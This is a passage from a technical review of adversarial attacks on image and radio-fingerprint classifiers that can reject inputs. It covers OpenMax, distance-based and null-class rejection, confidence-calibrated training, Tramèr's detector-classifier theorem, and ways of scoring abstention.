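The 2017 study used a network with ordinary training. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* and its longer 2022 version, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, applied OpenMax to both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with only five steps, and neither used the MAVs. They raised the loss for the correct class on known images and for the network's predicted class on unknown images.

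The table gives the PGD results from the 2022 version. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Accuracy | 96.0% | 39.3% | 75.8% |
| SVHN | AUROC | 91.3% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.1% | 13.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 81.2% | 45.6% | 68.8% |
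| TinyImageNet | Accuracy | 56.8% | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | AUROC | 59.5% | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| ImageNet, 100 known classes | Accuracy | 64.8% | 0.4% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 known classes | AUROC | 68.5% | 49.8% | 54.1% |

With ordinary training, even a weak attack that was not designed to fool OpenMax made it no better than chance at detecting unknown images. This is worse than the 2017 results with extreme targets suggest. One reason may be that the attack altered the known images as well as the unknown ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

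In another test, *Open-set Adversarial Defense* used OpenMax, with a threshold of 0.95, to label CIFAR-10 images and reject images from other collections. When the unknown images came from one of these collections, PGD reduced the F-measure, averaged over the classes, from 78.9 to 4.7 out of 100. Rejecting everything would have scored about 6 if known and unknown images were equally common.

Adversarial training recovered some of the loss, raising the F-measure to 35.2 and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 68.8%. So OpenMax can still separate known from unknown images to some extent when the features it uses are more stable. But these networks were tested with the same five-step attack they had trained against, and neither study aimed LOTS at their class averages. Their detection rates against an adaptive attacker are probably lower.

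### Making familiar images look unknown

LOTS makes OpenMax accept images that it should reject. The opposite attack, which makes a system reject images that it should accept, matters wherever a refusal has serious consequences. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of attack on the largest-logit score in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 83% without an attack. An iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.07 (about 18 levels out of 255) reduced it to 1% by altering only the unknown images, and to 6% by altering only the known ones, almost completely reversing the ranking of known and unknown images.

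They found that raising a logit was very easy, while hiding a familiar image was harder because the attacker may have to lower many logits at once. Hiding a familiar image is probably easier against OpenMax. The attacker can move the image's activation vector far enough from the class's mean activation vector in any direction, as long as the top logits stay positive. Even raising the correct logit too far works.

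### Radio transmitters

Engineers also use OpenMax for security. Every radio transmitter has small hardware flaws that distort its signal, and a receiver can treat these distortions as a fingerprint. In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ten legitimate devices and tested whether several methods, including OpenMax, could detect five rogue ones.

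With clear signals, OpenMax's AUROC ranged from 78% to 92%, depending on the rogue device. Their method, which checks how well a second network reconstructs the features, reached at least 98.7%. With the noisiest simulated signals, OpenMax did better than their method on four of the five devices, but its best AUROC was only 68%. Its relative strength in noise is one of the few recent results in its favour. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports another, that OpenMax handles unknown images well when they are very different from the known classes, though it loses this advantage when they are similar.

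The rogue devices in the radio experiment sent ordinary signals and did not try to imitate a legitimate device. Attacks on other fingerprinting systems suggest that such imitation could succeed. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked closed-set classifiers. Targeted PGD made the classifiers attribute up to 98.9% of data packets to a chosen device. A single fixed disturbance, computed with almost no knowledge of the system, caused errors on 81.7% of packets.

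These attacks added the disturbance directly to the classifier's input. In *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020), an unauthorised transmitter instead learned to distort its own signal, using only the receiver's accept or reject decisions. In a simulation with a fairly clear signal, the receiver went from accepting almost none of its transmissions to accepting nearly all of them after about 25,600 decisions. That receiver used a single sigmoid output instead of OpenMax, but a receiver with OpenMax that reported its rejections would give an attacker the same kind of feedback.

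## Other classifiers with a reject option, tested under attack

OpenMax represents each class by a single average and uses only the logits, so its failure against LOTS could come from those two choices. Some other classifiers with a reject option measure the distance to many training images or check several layers. Others have a trained "none of these" class, or are trained to give low confidence to any input that isn't very close to a training image.

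### Distance from the training data

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) studies the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns new objects from a human teacher. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network, so it uses a fixed ImageNet network to turn each camera image into 4,096 features and retrains only a set of support vector machines, one per object. Melis and colleagues based the machines' scores on radial basis functions (RBFs), which decrease as the features move away from those of the training images. The robot rejects an image if no object has a positive score. Unlike OpenMax, this method compares the image with many training images, so it can represent an object with several typical appearances.

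Their white-box attack lowered the correct object's score relative to the highest wrong one. The formula has no term for rejection, but it favours errors in which the wrong object leads by a large margin, which also tends to push that object's score above zero. They tested sets of 7 and 28 objects and counted a rejected attack as a success for the robot. In most cases, accuracy fell more slowly with rejection than without it. The largest change they tried was equivalent to changing every pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255.

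With rejection, very small attacks improved the robot's measured accuracy, probably because they moved images just outside the familiar region. Larger changes moved the images into the region of a wrong object, where their features resemble those of real training images. A stricter threshold helped considerably but also rejected more ordinary images.

Melis and colleagues trace the remaining weakness to the fixed network. They changed images by a length of 10, far less than one brightness level per pixel value, and measured how far the features moved. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. No classifier placed on top of these features can undo that magnification, and neither can OpenMax.

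Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One of these, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer, and rejects inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, an attack that ignored the detector put 80% of the adversarial images in denser regions than the original images, so no density threshold could work.

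The density method did better on MNIST, where it detected attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty for low density to their attack, which again produced undetected adversarial examples. The average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice it. The attacker didn't need the defender's training images, since a separate sample one-twentieth the size of the training set worked equally well.

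Adversarial changes build up from layer to layer, so they might be detectable in an earlier layer. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) trained an RBF support vector machine on each of three layers and another to combine their outputs. They set the threshold to reject 10% of ordinary images, which is a high rate of false rejections. Their attack was designed against this defence and raised the combined score of the highest-scoring wrong class while lowering that of the correct class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, checking three layers worked slightly better than checking only the last one, and both methods beat a network without rejection until the changes became large.

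This advantage seems to have been mostly due to a weak attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), four of whom had helped to invent the three-layer method, re-tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The original style of attack left 75% accuracy. It used the raw gradient, which becomes tiny where the RBF scores flatten out, so the attack stalled and sometimes got stuck among rejected inputs. More steps and a different attack loss reduced accuracy to 3%, and a standard automated attack reduced it to 2%. In the same study, an adversarially trained network with no reject option kept 48%.

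Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, trained the whole network for rejection by distance, instead of adding it afterwards. The network computes a distance dₖ from the image's features to each class k, picks the class with the smallest distance, and rejects the image if even that one exceeds a threshold. For an image of class y, the training loss is

d_y + Σ max(0, λ − dⱼ), summed over the wrong classes j.

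This pulls the image towards its own class and pushes every other class away until it is at least λ from the image.

They attacked 100 MNIST digits, targeting all nine wrong labels for each. The table compares this network with an ordinary softmax network that can't reject anything. They set the rejection threshold so that accuracy on ordinary digits was 98% or 95%. They trained some networks on images with added random noise. The middle columns give the average number of targets, out of nine, that two attacks reached. The last column gives the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, under L-BFGS, a slower attack that searches for a small change.

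| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | L-BFGS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| RBF, 98%, trained with noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| RBF, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| RBF, 95%, trained with noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

The middle columns are hard to trust. The iterated attack reached only about one target in nine on the undefended softmax network, which a good targeted attack should fool almost every time. Against the RBF network it succeeded 98% of the time, though with larger changes. The RBF network's average confidence in ordinary digits was sometimes more than 10¹⁰⁰ times its confidence in successful FGSM images. Outputs that extreme can make gradients vanish, as they did for Pang and colleagues' centre loss.

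The L-BFGS results are more informative. The attack often succeeded, and at the 98% threshold its changes to the images were about 50% larger than against softmax, with or without the added noise, which suggests a modest gain in robustness. But the changes were smaller at the stricter threshold, even though any image that passes that threshold also passes the looser one. So either the attack failed on the hardest images at the stricter threshold, or it wasn't finding the smallest changes.

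The benefit was larger for fooling images. When L-BFGS started from random noise instead of a digit, it needed changes about nine times as large for the RBF network as for the softmax network (0.089 and 0.010, both trained with noise). Distance-based rejection therefore helps most far from the training data, where claim 3 about unbounded class regions applies.

### A trained "none of these" class

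A softmax layer can itself reject inputs if it has an extra output and is trained with examples for that output, called *null samples*. Suppose all images lie on a line, with cats at 1 and dogs at −1. An ordinary network puts the boundary near 0 and classifies everything to the right as a cat. Null samples at 0 and 5 raise the loss if the network confidently classifies them as cats, so the cat region might shrink to between 0.5 and 3. A cat is now only 0.5 from a boundary instead of 1, but 1.5 from the nearest input classified as a dog.

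Where the null samples lie matters a great deal. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, points out that there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size, so random noise can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Roos compared three kinds of null sample: uniform noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Null samples made up half of the training images.

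To test the networks, Roos made FGSM images on an ordinary network, using the smallest ε that made it misclassify. Training on noise alone gave little protection. Networks trained with averaged digits assigned most of the attacked images to the null class. Those trained with both averaged and shuffled digits gave almost no wrong labels at any ε up to 1, and their accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%.

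Roos's explanation is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the digits sit near the corners of the cube of possible images. FGSM moves a digit along the faces of this cube towards another corner, and the averaged digits lie on the same faces. If this is right, the method may work less well for photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. The best networks also rejected nearly every attacked image with ε above 0.1, including many that people can easily read.

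Roos's attacker knew nothing about the null class and used only one-step attacks generated on a different network. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) also uses a null label to defend against attacks transferred from another network. Both settings are less demanding than a white-box attack.

Carlini and Wagner ran a white-box attack on a similar design by Grosse and colleagues, who trained an extra class on adversarial examples. On MNIST, this defense caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner made by attacking the original network. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The attack needed no adjustment because it already raises the target class's logit above all the others, including the extra class's.

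Hiding the weights didn't stop an attacker who trained a substitute with the same defence on separate images. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as often as without the defence, with changes only 4% larger. Roos's attacker could also have trained a substitute with a null class. Roos's null samples differ from those of Grosse and colleagues, so networks trained with them might resist attacks better, but Roos didn't test these networks with PGD or any other strong attack.

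On CIFAR-10, the extra class helped little even against an attacker who ignored it. To catch 70% of the adversarial examples, the classifier also had to reject 40% of the ordinary photographs.

A similar attack works when the detector is a separate network. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class, whose logit is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's score. If the classifier's largest logit is positive, the extra class's logit exceeds it exactly when the detector would reject the image. Their usual attack on this function fooled both networks at once, again with 100% success on MNIST.

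Another of the ten detectors randomly switches off parts of the network and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner designed their first attack on the combined function with this defence in mind, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these changes had to be about five times as large as for an undefended network, the biggest increase they found on that dataset, but people still couldn't see them.

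### Training for low confidence

The attacks described so far change an input until the network is confident in a wrong class. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried to make such inputs hard to find. Pang and colleagues (2018) had already discussed using confidence to detect adversarial examples, but Stutz and colleagues also attacked the network during training.

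Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with their usual labels. For the other half, the attack looks for the permitted change that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. Training then pulls the network's output on this altered image towards a mixture of the correct label and an even split among all K classes. The correct label gets the weight

λ = (1 − min(1, s/ε))¹⁰,

where s is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the limit. With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 at a tenth of the limit and 0.10, practically an even split, at half the limit. The hope is that the network also stays unsure beyond the limit, where training never looks.

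Stutz and colleagues had every network in their comparison reject images below a confidence threshold, set so that the network accepted 99% of the ordinary images it classified correctly. They used up to seven attacks, most of which were designed to maximise confidence in a wrong class, with many restarts, and scored each image by the most successful attack. The table gives the error rate among images for which the network accepts at least one permitted version. "Per pixel" means the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "length" means the Euclidean length of the whole change.

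| Dataset and limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel (used in training) | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 per pixel | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, length 3 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, 0.03 per pixel (used in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 per pixel | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, length 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
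| CIFAR-10, 0.03 per pixel (used in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 per pixel | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, length 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The first column of results shows most clearly whether rejection alone protects a network. With ordinary training, a confidence threshold stopped almost nothing once the attacker aimed for high confidence. Adding a detector that measures how far an image's features are from the class averages did only slightly better. Its error rate at the training limit was 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.0% on SVHN, although the attacks weren't designed to evade it. This agrees with the results for the density detector and the three-layer method on CIFAR-10.

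Against the kind of attack used in training, most of the protection comes from adversarial training. The calibrated version was better on SVHN and worse on the other two datasets. With the same reject option, TRADES, the adversarial training method that penalises changes in the output, had an error rate of 43.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.4% for the calibrated network. However, TRADES used a much larger network.

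Rejection seems to matter more for other kinds of change. The calibrated network handled these far better than ordinary adversarial training in most cases, but it needed both its training and rejection to do so, because it is trained to be unsure about altered images rather than to label them correctly. It also loses less accuracy on ordinary images. Before any rejection, the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 8.3% with ordinary training, 16.6% with adversarial training and 10.1% with the calibrated version. Adversarial training trains the network to give a confident label everywhere within the limit, even where images of another class may lie, while the calibrated version can remain unsure there.

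The results for fooling images follow the same pattern as for RBF networks. Attacks that started from random noise got past the threshold 75.0% of the time against the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and never against the calibrated network. The detector based on class averages let through 2.4% of them.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the attacks. On SVHN, the best single run fooled the calibrated network on 23.6% of images, but all the runs together fooled it on 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues reasonably take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to break, but it also suggests that further runs might find more errors.

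Pintor and colleagues later ran two standard automated attacks on the calibrated network and measured an accuracy of 90%, far better than the results Stutz and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 with their own, much stronger attacks. Pintor and colleagues don't regard the 90% as a sign of robustness, because the automated attacks also failed on all ten images tested with no limit on the changes. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class.

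Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a weaker but still substantial effect. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on MNIST, the calibrated network labelled correctly or safely rejected 75.5% of the digits. The failure rate was therefore about 24.5%, compared with the 11.9% that Stutz and colleagues reported. Only about two points of that gap arise because Chen and colleagues also count the rejection of an unaltered digit as a failure.

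The network is also very easy to push into refusing. For 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02. Its protection against wrong labels therefore comes partly from refusing to classify inputs, and an attacker who only wants refusals can easily cause them.

### Refusing near the boundary

Chen and colleagues analyse a simple way to add rejection to any two-class classifier by refusing every input within a certain distance of the decision boundary. Suppose an attacker can move an image by 8 units and the classifier refuses everything within 2 units of the boundary. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must move the image more than 2 units past the boundary, so only images that start within 6 units of it are at risk, instead of 8 without rejection. However, a change of 2 units is enough to force a refusal for any image that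 starts within 4 units of the boundary.

The rule therefore helps only the images whose original margins are between 6 and 8. Paiton and colleagues' measurements suggest that hardly any images have margins near the attacker's limit in an ordinary network, and that many more do in an adversarially trained one. Rejecting images near the boundary can add to the margins that training provides but can't replace them.

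Chen and colleagues' own defence draws on this analysis and combines rejection with adversarial training. They score it with a loss that counts both wrong labels and refusals, and that penalises refusals most heavily when the image was barely altered. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced this loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods under strong adaptive attacks, including kinds of attack it had not trained on. The gain is real but small, and because all the defences compared can reject inputs, the result doesn't isolate what rejection contributes.

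*ATRO* (2020) trains a classifier together with a separate function that decides when to reject. Its training attack targets both at once, which according to the paper is stronger than attacking the classifier alone. A separate function can also learn to reject inputs that no confidence threshold would reject.

Some of the evidence for rejection comes from proofs, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. According to Chen and colleagues, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) adapted provably robust defences so that the classifier may either label an altered image correctly or detect it. This improved the proven protection, especially against large changes. Balcan and colleagues (2023) proved that classifiers without a reject option are vulnerable to an attacker who can change an image's features within a random subspace, and that a nearest-neighbour classifier with a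 distance threshold can resist this attacker. This is a rare case in which having to choose a class provably causes the vulnerability. But the attacker changes features rather than pixels, so the proof doesn't establish what happens after a small change to a photograph.

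## Limits on what rejection can achieve, and how to score it

Detectors of adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit that applies to every detector design, not just the ones that have failed. Anyone with a classifier that copes with altered images by rejecting them can build one that never rejects anything and copes with changes half as large, although the new classifier may take impossibly long to run.

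### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. A detector is robust on an image within distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of it.

Suppose that all images lie on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. A detector answers "cat" up to 2 and "dog" from 8 onwards, and it rejects the band in between. It is robust on both images within a distance of 6, since a cat moved to 6 is still inside the band. Now an attacker moves the cat by 3, and the new classifier has to name a class:

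1. It runs the detector on the altered image, at 3. If the detector named a class, the classifier would repeat it, but the detector rejects.
2. It searches everything within 3 of the altered image, from 0 to 6, for an input that the detector accepts.
3. It gives the detector's label for that input. The accepted inputs in this range lie between 0 and 2, so the answer is "cat".

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original cat is within 3 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds also has the correct label, because it is within 3 of the altered image and so within 6 of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. This reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If a detector is robust within ε on 75% of images, the new classifier correctly labels at least 75% of images even when an attacker changes them by up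 to ε/2.

The line example shows the factor of two. No classifier can protect both images against changes larger than 5, because it must assign the halfway point to one of them. A detector that accepts only a tiny region around each image can protect both against changes of up to almost 10. Similarly, an error-correcting code in which any two codewords differ in at least three places can detect two errors but correct only one.

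Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with its boundary at 5 is robust within 3 on both images. It can be turned into a detector by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within 3 of it, which recreates the band from 2 to 8. This detector never accepts a cat moved by up to 6 as a dog, because the classifier would then have to label everything within 3 of the altered cat "dog", including the point halfway back to the original. That point is within 3 of the original cat, so the classifier labels it "cat".

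Unlike the first construction, the converse lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The detector rejects even an unaltered image if the decision boundary is within ε/2, so its accuracy on these images drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Checking published claims

The new classifier is impractical for deep networks because searching the neighbourhood of a photograph is intractable. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. He compares the accuracy its designers report at ε with that of the best known ordinary classifier at ε/2. If the detector's accuracy is far higher, its designers are implicitly claiming a breakthrough in robust classification.

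Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this check, though none of their designers had mentioned a breakthrough. Miller and colleagues reported that their detector handled 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of length 2.9, while the best classifier managed 30% at half that length. Raghuram and colleagues reported 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks at length 4. Even if no image is counted in more than one of these groups, that leaves 56% of images handled correctly, compared with 10% for the best classifier at length 2. On MNIST, they allowed changes longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

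Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which explains many of the inflated figures. A claim that passes the check can still be false.

The same reasoning applies to OpenMax. If it could reject or correctly label most images despite any change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, then searching around each input would yield a classifier robust to changes of up to 4 levels, even though the underlying network had never trained on adversarial examples. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% robust accuracy at 4 levels.

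The check assumes that unlimited computing time alone wouldn't produce much more robust classifiers. Tramèr argues that data are the scarcer resource. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, robustness requires extra data however much computation is available.

A newer theorem weakens this assumption a little. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that, for two-class problems, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when success must be guaranteed on every possible distribution of data. The method trains a robust classifier on every subset of the examples and takes a vote, whereas a single robustly trained classifier can fail. So extra computation can sometimes provide robustness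 without extra data. Schmidt and colleagues' task still requires additional data, though, and a detector that fails the check by 45 points is still suspect.

The theorem still allows useful detectors, because doubling the size of change that a system can withstand is a real gain, and a fast detector may exist where no fast classifier does. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4 levels, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues provably handles 37% at 8 levels, which is close to the factor of two. The theorem also covers only altered images of known classes, so it does not limit how well a system can reject unknown classes or fooling images.

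### One system, 40% or 75% robust

Suppose that an attacker alters 100 images, and a system labels 40 correctly, rejects 35 and mislabels 25.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, with rejections as errors | 40/100 | 40% |
| Robust accuracy, with rejections as safe | (40 + 35)/100 | 75% |
| Robust error with rejection | 25/100 | 25% |
| Coverage, the share of images accepted | 65/100 | 65% |
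| Error rate among accepted images | 25/65 | 38% |

None of these figures means much without the *false rejection rate*, the share of unaltered images from known classes that the system rejects. A system that rejects everything would otherwise have a robust error of zero. Tramèr's definition prevents this by counting an image as a failure if the system rejects it before any attack. If the system had already rejected 10 of the 35 rejected images before the attack, the 75% would fall to 65%.

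Changing the rejection threshold changes both coverage and the error rate among accepted images, so a curve of one against the other is more informative than a single point. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many kinds of adversarial training in this way. Several raised robust accuracy but made the network's uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. The network with the highest robust accuracy may therefore not be the best one to combine with a reject option. The attacks in the study were designed to produce wrong labels but not to get them past the reject option, so an adaptive attacker might cause more accepted errors than the curves show.

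### Rejections as the attacker's goal

The 40% figure may be too high. If the attacker was trying to cause wrong labels, they might easily have got some of the 40 correctly labelled images rejected instead. Suppose a second attack aims for rejection and succeeds on 30 of them. Robustness then falls to 10% if rejections count as errors, but stays at 75% if they don't.

Enevoldsen and colleagues call a forced rejection "false novelty" and the acceptance of an unknown input "false familiarity". *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) applies two older terms from computer security to classifiers. Getting past a system violates its integrity, and locking out legitimate users violates its availability. A reject option can protect integrity while making availability easier to attack.

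Chen and colleagues therefore run two attacks on each image. The first tries to make the system reject the image, for example by lowering the network's highest class probability, and may use only a fraction α of the permitted change. The second tries to make the system accept a wrong label and may use all of the permitted change. The image counts as a failure if either attack succeeds. Rejections of altered images never count as errors at α = 0 and always do at α = 1, so the two ways of scoring are the ends of one curve.

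The failure rate can rise steeply when rejecting a slightly changed input counts as a failure. Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated network rejects almost every MNIST digit after some tiny change, so counting those rejections raises its failure rate from 24.5% to 99.4%. For Chen and colleagues' own boundary-based defence, the same step raises the failure rate only from 9.6% to 9.7%.

Which end of the curve matters depends on what happens after a rejection and on who controls the input. At a door with face recognition, a stranger who tries to pass as an employee controls only their own image. If the system rejects them, a guard checks their papers, so the stranger gains nothing by forcing a rejection, and 75% is the right figure. That figure would not apply if the attacker could tamper with the camera, because the guard would then have to check every employee.

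In a moving car, there may be no time for anyone to take over. Stickers on a speed-limit sign affect every passing car, and a car that can't read the sign may not know how to react. The cautious figure is then 40%, or less after an attack aimed at rejection. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) are more optimistic in *Playing it Safe*, because a car that is unsure about an object could steer around it, come to a controlled stop or ask a person to take over. That suggests penalizing a rejection, but less than a wrong label. If an unnecessary stop is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, the 25 wrong labels and 35 rejections among the 100 images do as much harm as 25 + 35/5 = 32 wrong labels.

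Rejecting an input is safest when classifying it would trigger a drastic action. *When Not to Classify* (2017) cites medical decisions based on automated screening, robot movements and financial transactions as examples.

### What abstaining costs on ordinary images

Laidlaw and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. They first took an adversarially trained network and rejected every image for which PGD found a different label within 4 or 8 levels. Their own method, CARL, trains a network with an extra "abstain" class. For attacked training images, the loss is low if either the correct class or "abstain" has a high probability, and a weight sets how much these images count.

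| System | Ordinary images: correct | Rejected | Wrong | Accepted wrong label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Reject within 4 levels of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Reject within 8 levels | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, weight 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, weight 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Lowering the last column to about 12% means rejecting nearly half of ordinary photographs. CARL's advantage over the simple rule is only a few points, although CARL faced six attacks and the simple rule only one. At these settings, CARL also rejected almost all images of pure noise, though it had not trained on any.

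The rule rejects an image if PGD finds a change of at most 4 levels that alters its predicted class. This is Tramèr's second construction for ε = 8, with PGD in place of a perfect search. If PGD finds every such change, robust accuracy is 62.9% when rejections count as safe, compared with 49.1% for the network without rejection. Accuracy on ordinary images falls by 14 points, about as much as robust accuracy rises. If rejections count as errors, the rule makes the system worse, because with it an image needs a margin of 12 levels to be accepted and classified correctly after a change of 8.

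Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that for two-class problems a trade-off of this kind exists whichever inputs the classifier rejects. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, found a similar trade-off in a simpler problem, where a detector must decide which of two known distributions produced a batch of samples, and an attacker may have replaced some of the samples. The best detector accepts batches that look close enough to either distribution and abstains on those in between. Widening the accepted regions reduces false rejections but makes it easier for the attacker to get a batch accepted as coming from the wrong distribution.

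### When permission to abstain provably helps

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses people who alter what a classifier sees to get a better decision. It concludes that the option to abstain never leaves the decision-maker worse off if they use it optimally. This is unsurprising, since the decision-maker could choose never to abstain.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) proved a much larger benefit from rejection in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker can move an image's features any distance, but only along a random direction (or within a random subspace). If the classifier must always name a class, at least one class covers no more than half of any very large ball in feature space. For almost every image of that class, the attacker succeeds with probability about one half or more, however well separated the classes are.

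Now suppose the classifier accepts only inputs within a distance τ of a training example. To cause a wrong label, the random line must pass within τ of an example from another class. If that example is 10τ away, the chance is about 1 in 200 with three features and at most 10⁻⁹⁹ with a hundred. This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, which limits the attacker's distance, not the direction. The benefit depends on the direction being random, but LOTS, the attack that defeated OpenMax, follows a gradient straight towards the chosen class.

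Other recent proofs concern a learner that receives inputs one at a time and sees the correct label after each answer. Most of the inputs may come from an attacker, who can choose any input but can't falsify labels. Wrong answers and abstentions on natural inputs count as errors, but abstentions on the attacker's inputs don't.

A simple case shows why abstaining helps. Suppose that every number below some unknown threshold is a "no" and every number above it is a "yes". An attacker can keep choosing numbers between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", where the learner can only guess. A learner that abstains in this gap never makes a mistake. After n natural inputs, the next one falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1), so a million natural inputs cause only about 30 wrongful abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy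 Settings* (2025) studies how to limit abstentions while allowing no mistakes.

Edelman and Goel (2026) constructed a harder problem in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. It uses a simple family of rules for which any learner that doesn't know the natural distribution makes on the order of √T errors in T rounds. The attacker hides the natural inputs in one of about √T similar-looking blocks, so abstaining is wrong with probability about 1/√T, and guessing is about as risky. A learner that knows the distribution can keep its errors to the order of log T.

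Edelman and Goel also gave a method for learning straight-line boundaries in the plane, with errors over T rounds that grow roughly like T^(2/3). They contrast this with an earlier proof that an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can defeat any learner of such boundaries that cannot abstain. The two results differ in more than abstention, because the attacker in the earlier work could add many examples to spoil a single prediction, and one error would barely affect the total over T rounds.

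In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave a method for every family of rules that is learnable from ordinary random data (those with a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a family is). If the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance, the method keeps both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 32,000 in a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. They proved the same rate for linear classifiers against an attacker who adapts to the learner's answers. It is still unknown whether a learner can keep both kinds of error to a vanishing share of the rounds for every such family against an adaptive attacker.
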